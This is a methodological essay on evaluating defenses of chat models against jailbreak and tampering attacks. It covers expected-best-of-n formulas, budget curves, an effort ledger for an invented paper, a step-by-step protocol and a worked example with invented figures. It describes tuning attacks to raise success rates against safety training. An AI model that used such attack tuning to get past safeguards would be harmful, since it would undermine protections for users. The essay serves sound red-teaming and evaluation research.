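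Suppose a team tries B random settings and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. If someone draws n scores at random from this list, the chance that all of them are at most vᵢ is (i/B)ⁿ. The expected best is therefore

E(n) = Σ vᵢ · [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

where the bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the highest score drawn.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average, because it can draw the same trial more than once. Their alternative averages the best score over every possible group of n different trials:

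U(n) = Σ vᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

For example, suppose five random settings of an attack have success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%. Among the ten possible pairs, the higher rate is 20% in one, 30% in two, 40% in three and 70% in four, so U(2) = (20 + 60 + 120 + 280)/10 = 48%.

| Trials | Original estimate E(n) | Corrected estimate U(n) |
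|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 70.0% |

When the score is an attack's success rate, an estimate that is too low makes the defense look stronger than it is, so evaluators should use the corrected estimate. Neither formula predicts the results of more than B trials.

Five trials are too few for a reliable curve. Without the 70% result, the best rate in this example would be 40%. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials, and which classifier's estimated curve looked better depended on the sample. They show how to draw confidence bands around the curves and suggest a tentative rule for reading them. The evidence for a difference is weak if one band excludes the other method's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and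 strong if the bands don't overlap.

Both formulas assume independent random trials, but a program such as Optuna, which TamperBench used, chooses new settings based on earlier results. For such a search, an evaluator can repeat the whole search several times and average the best results found after each number of trials.

### Plotting attack and defense together

An evaluator can show both sides on one graph, with the tuning budget on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical axis. The graph needs three curves:

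- The defense's curve falls. It shows the lowest ASR the developers can expect after trying n versions of the defense against the attack they used during development. To calculate it, apply the formula to 100% minus the ASR.
- The attack's curve on the finished defense rises. It shows the highest ASR an attacker can expect after trying n settings.
- The attack's curve on the undefended model shows how well the same search does without the defense.

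The defense's curve ends at the number a paper would publish if it had not tuned its attack. If the attack's curve on the finished defense rises far above that number, the published result depended on a weak attack. The gap between the two attack curves estimates how much the defense helps at each tuning budget.

If one side's trials use more resources than the other's, Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average resources used per trial, measured in one of the units discussed earlier.

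Giving both sides the same number of trials can still be unfair if one side searches a better range. Suppose the developers know their defense well enough to choose a range in which 20% of the settings work. The evaluator takes the attack's range from papers on other models, and only 2% of its settings work on this defense. With ten trials each, the developers have an 89% chance of finding a good setting and the evaluator has an 18% chance. The evaluator would need about 110 trials for the same 89% chance.

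Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can make such comparisons fair, because nobody can measure how much past experience went into choosing a search range. Evaluators can still catch some bad ranges by checking whether the best settings lie near the edge of the range. Cooper and colleagues kept moving Adam's range until its results started to get worse, then ran the main search. Trials used to find the range should also count toward the tuning budget.

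Lucic and colleagues accept that methods with fewer settings have an advantage, since people who use the methods face the same search for good settings. This argument also applies to an attacker with little time, who will prefer attacks that are easy to tune. It doesn't support a claim that no attack works, because a patient attacker can also use attacks that are hard to tune. Another option is to ban per-task tuning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a track of AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, in which one fixed group of settings must work on nine different tasks. AutoAttack applies a similar rule to attacks.

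Unequal budgets don't always matter. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method wins with the smaller budget, giving it a larger one won't change the winner. So an attack that breaks a defense after five trials has broken it, even if the defense's developers had sixty. When the attack fails, readers need to know how much effort each side made.

### An effort ledger

A reader can compare tuning effort by filling in a table with one column for the attack and one for the defense. Many entries may be blank. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

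The ledger below describes an invented paper. Its authors trained a chat model to resist jailbreaks and report that the ASR of an "adaptive" attack fell from 62% to 8% on 100 harmful requests.

| | Defense | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 60 | 1, the published default |
| Compute | 1,200 GPU-hours | 3 GPU-hours |
| Seeds | 5 per setting, best kept | 1 |
| Person-hours | Not stated | Not stated |
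| Information used | The attack's code and its successful prompts | Not stated |
| Feedback | ASR after every training run | A judge's score for every reply |
| Stopping rule | Not stated | First success or 200 queries |
| Data used for selection | The 100 requests in the final test | None |

The paper calls its attack adaptive but doesn't report whether the attacker knew how the model had been trained, so its results can't support any claim about attackers who know the defense. The missing stopping rule for the defense also matters, because the authors may have stopped tuning as soon as they saw a low ASR. The missing person-hours are less serious. They are needed to show that the defense takes a lot of work to break, but not to compare ASRs.

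Two of the completed rows weaken the result more than the blank ones do. The authors tried sixty settings of the defense and one of the attack. They also kept the best of 300 training runs as measured on the test requests, so the 8% reflects the selection effect calculated in the first section. A reader can conclude only that one attack at its default settings succeeded on 8% of these requests against this copy of the model. The drop from 62% doesn't show how much the training helps, because the authors had 300 chances to find a model on which this attack worked badly.

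When a paper compares its defense with another, the ledger needs an extra column for the other defense. Brugere and colleagues could fill in more of this ledger than most. They ran INSEP's six rivals at published default settings in their main comparison, then gave five of the seven defenses 100 tuning trials each, excluding two that had training problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the tuned rivals averaged 0.763 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, while INSEP scored 0.776 even against the attack that damaged it most. INSEP's lead on that model is therefore unlikely to come from too little tuning of the five defenses in the search.

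The attack column is weaker. Brugere and colleagues chose the most damaging layer to edit for three of the five attacks, but they did not test an attacker who re-optimizes the refusal direction on the defended model. Their results are good evidence that INSEP beats these rivals against known attacks, but weaker evidence about how it would compare against an attack designed for INSEP.

### The protocol

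Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by working in a fixed order:

1. Fix the claim and the threat model. Write down the attack budget and the scoring rule before seeing any results.
2. Split the data into separate parts for tuning the defense, tuning the attack and the final test. Keep reworded copies of the same request in one part.
3. Tune the defense, with a limit on how much ordinary performance it may lose.
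4. Freeze the defense by saving its weights, code and thresholds.
5. Check that the attack can optimize, then tune it on the frozen defense. Run the same search separately on the undefended model and on every rival.
6. After any change to the defense, go back to step 3. Requests whose results influenced the change now count as data for tuning the defense, so use new ones for the attack.
7. Run the final test and report the budget curve, the worst case per input, failed attacks, benign performance and seeds.

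The worst case per input counts a request as broken if any of the attacks broke it. Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on request x and 0 if it fails. The figure to report is

worst-case ASR = the average over x of [ the highest s(a, x) over all attacks a ]

Running three attacks on every request uses three attack budgets, and the total has to stay within the threat model.

Benign performance is how well the system works when nobody attacks it. For a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy on ordinary inputs against the rejection threshold.

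### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer wants to show that a training method makes a chat model harder to jailbreak. The attacker knows the method but can't see the weights, and may send up to 600 messages for each harmful request. An attack succeeds if two people read the answer and agree that it is harmful. The developer has 800 harmful requests and sets aside 200 each for tuning the defense, tuning the attack, the final test and spares.

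The developer tries 40 random settings of the defense and rejects any that refuse more than 3% of ordinary requests. Against the attack used in development, the best version has an ASR of 9%. The developer then freezes that version and tries 40 random settings of the attack, including several kinds of search, with a limit of 200 messages per run. The best attack setting reaches an ASR of 58%.

The developer adds the successful attacks to the training data. This creates a new defense, so the developer returns to step 3 and replaces the requests already used in the attack search with the spare ones. The new version has an ASR of 7% against the development attack. The developer trains three copies with different seeds, freezes them and runs a new search of 40 attack settings on each. The table shows the expected best ASR for the first copy and the undefended model on the attack-tuning requests.

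| Attack settings tried | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 11% |
| 5 | 66% | 22% |
| 10 | 72% | 27% |
| 20 | 76% | 31% |
| 40 | 79% | 34% |

The defense helps at every budget shown, but the 7% was far too optimistic. The last 20 trials still added three points on the defended model, so a longer search would probably find a somewhat better attack.

For the final test, the developer picks the three settings that together broke the most tuning requests on each model. Three runs of 200 messages use the whole budget of 600. On the first copy, the best setting alone breaks 32% of the test requests and the three together break 41%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The other copies reach 38% and 47%, and the undefended model 86%. Refusals of ordinary requests rise from 0.9% to 2.8%. The developer also reports that attacks using suffixes optimized on a smaller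 model, and a day's work on handwritten prompts, added nothing on the tuning requests.

The developer could summarize the result like this: "An attacker who knew the training method got harmful answers to 38–47% of 200 held-out requests from three copies of the defended model, compared with 86% from the undefended model. The attacker used the best attacks found in 40 trials per model and sent at most 600 messages per request. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 0.9% to 2.8%."

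Other wordings would claim too much:

| Wording | Problem | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Reduces ASR to 7%" | The figure comes from the development attack and the tuning data. | "38–47% under the tuned attacks" |
| "Protects at least 53% of requests" | A better attack might break the rest. | "The attacks tried did not break 53–62% of requests" |
| "Robust to adaptive attacks" | It covers attacks that nobody tried and states no budget. | "Lowers the success of the listed attacks within 600 messages" |
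| "Better than method B" | The developer didn't test method B. | Nothing, until B goes through the same steps |

Even if the attacks had broken none of the 200 requests, their true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the result would put no upper limit on the success rate of a better attack.

### What a reviewer or a small laboratory can do

Reviewers can learn a lot without running any experiments. They can ask how many settings the authors tried for the attack and for the defense, and which data they used to choose the best ones. They can also ask for the results of every trial instead of only the best one, which is enough to draw the budget curves.

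A complete list of trials also allows a simple test of whether the winner was lucky. Cooper and colleagues suggest splitting the trials into groups, choosing a winner in each and accepting the conclusion only if the groups agree. With 40 trials of each of two defenses, a reviewer could make four groups, each with ten trials of each defense. In a looser version of the test, Cooper and colleagues found that 79% of their resampled comparisons contradicted the claim that a simpler algorithm was better than Adam, so a reader who required 80% agreement would have drawn no conclusion. The test can't show whether both searches left out an important setting.

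A small laboratory with access to the model can rerun the attack with more steps, new seeds and shuffled data. Five such runs were enough to overturn the published result for RepNoise. The laboratory can also run a stronger attack on a few inputs instead of a weak one on all of them. In the invented paper, the attack failed on 92 of 100 requests. Suppose the laboratory picks 20 of those 92 at random and breaks six with a better attack. The estimated ASR rises from 8% to 8 + 0.3 × 92, or about 36%. With so small a sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 58%, but even the low end is more than twice the published rate. The sample has to be random, because six successes on hand-picked requests would be weak evidence about the other 72.

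A small laboratory that proposes its own defense can save money by testing fewer models and rival defenses and claiming less, while still tuning the attack properly on the models it keeps. It should also release the exact model it tested. Carlini and colleagues ask for a script that runs the whole defense on an input with one command. They report that when Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses from ICLR 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them.
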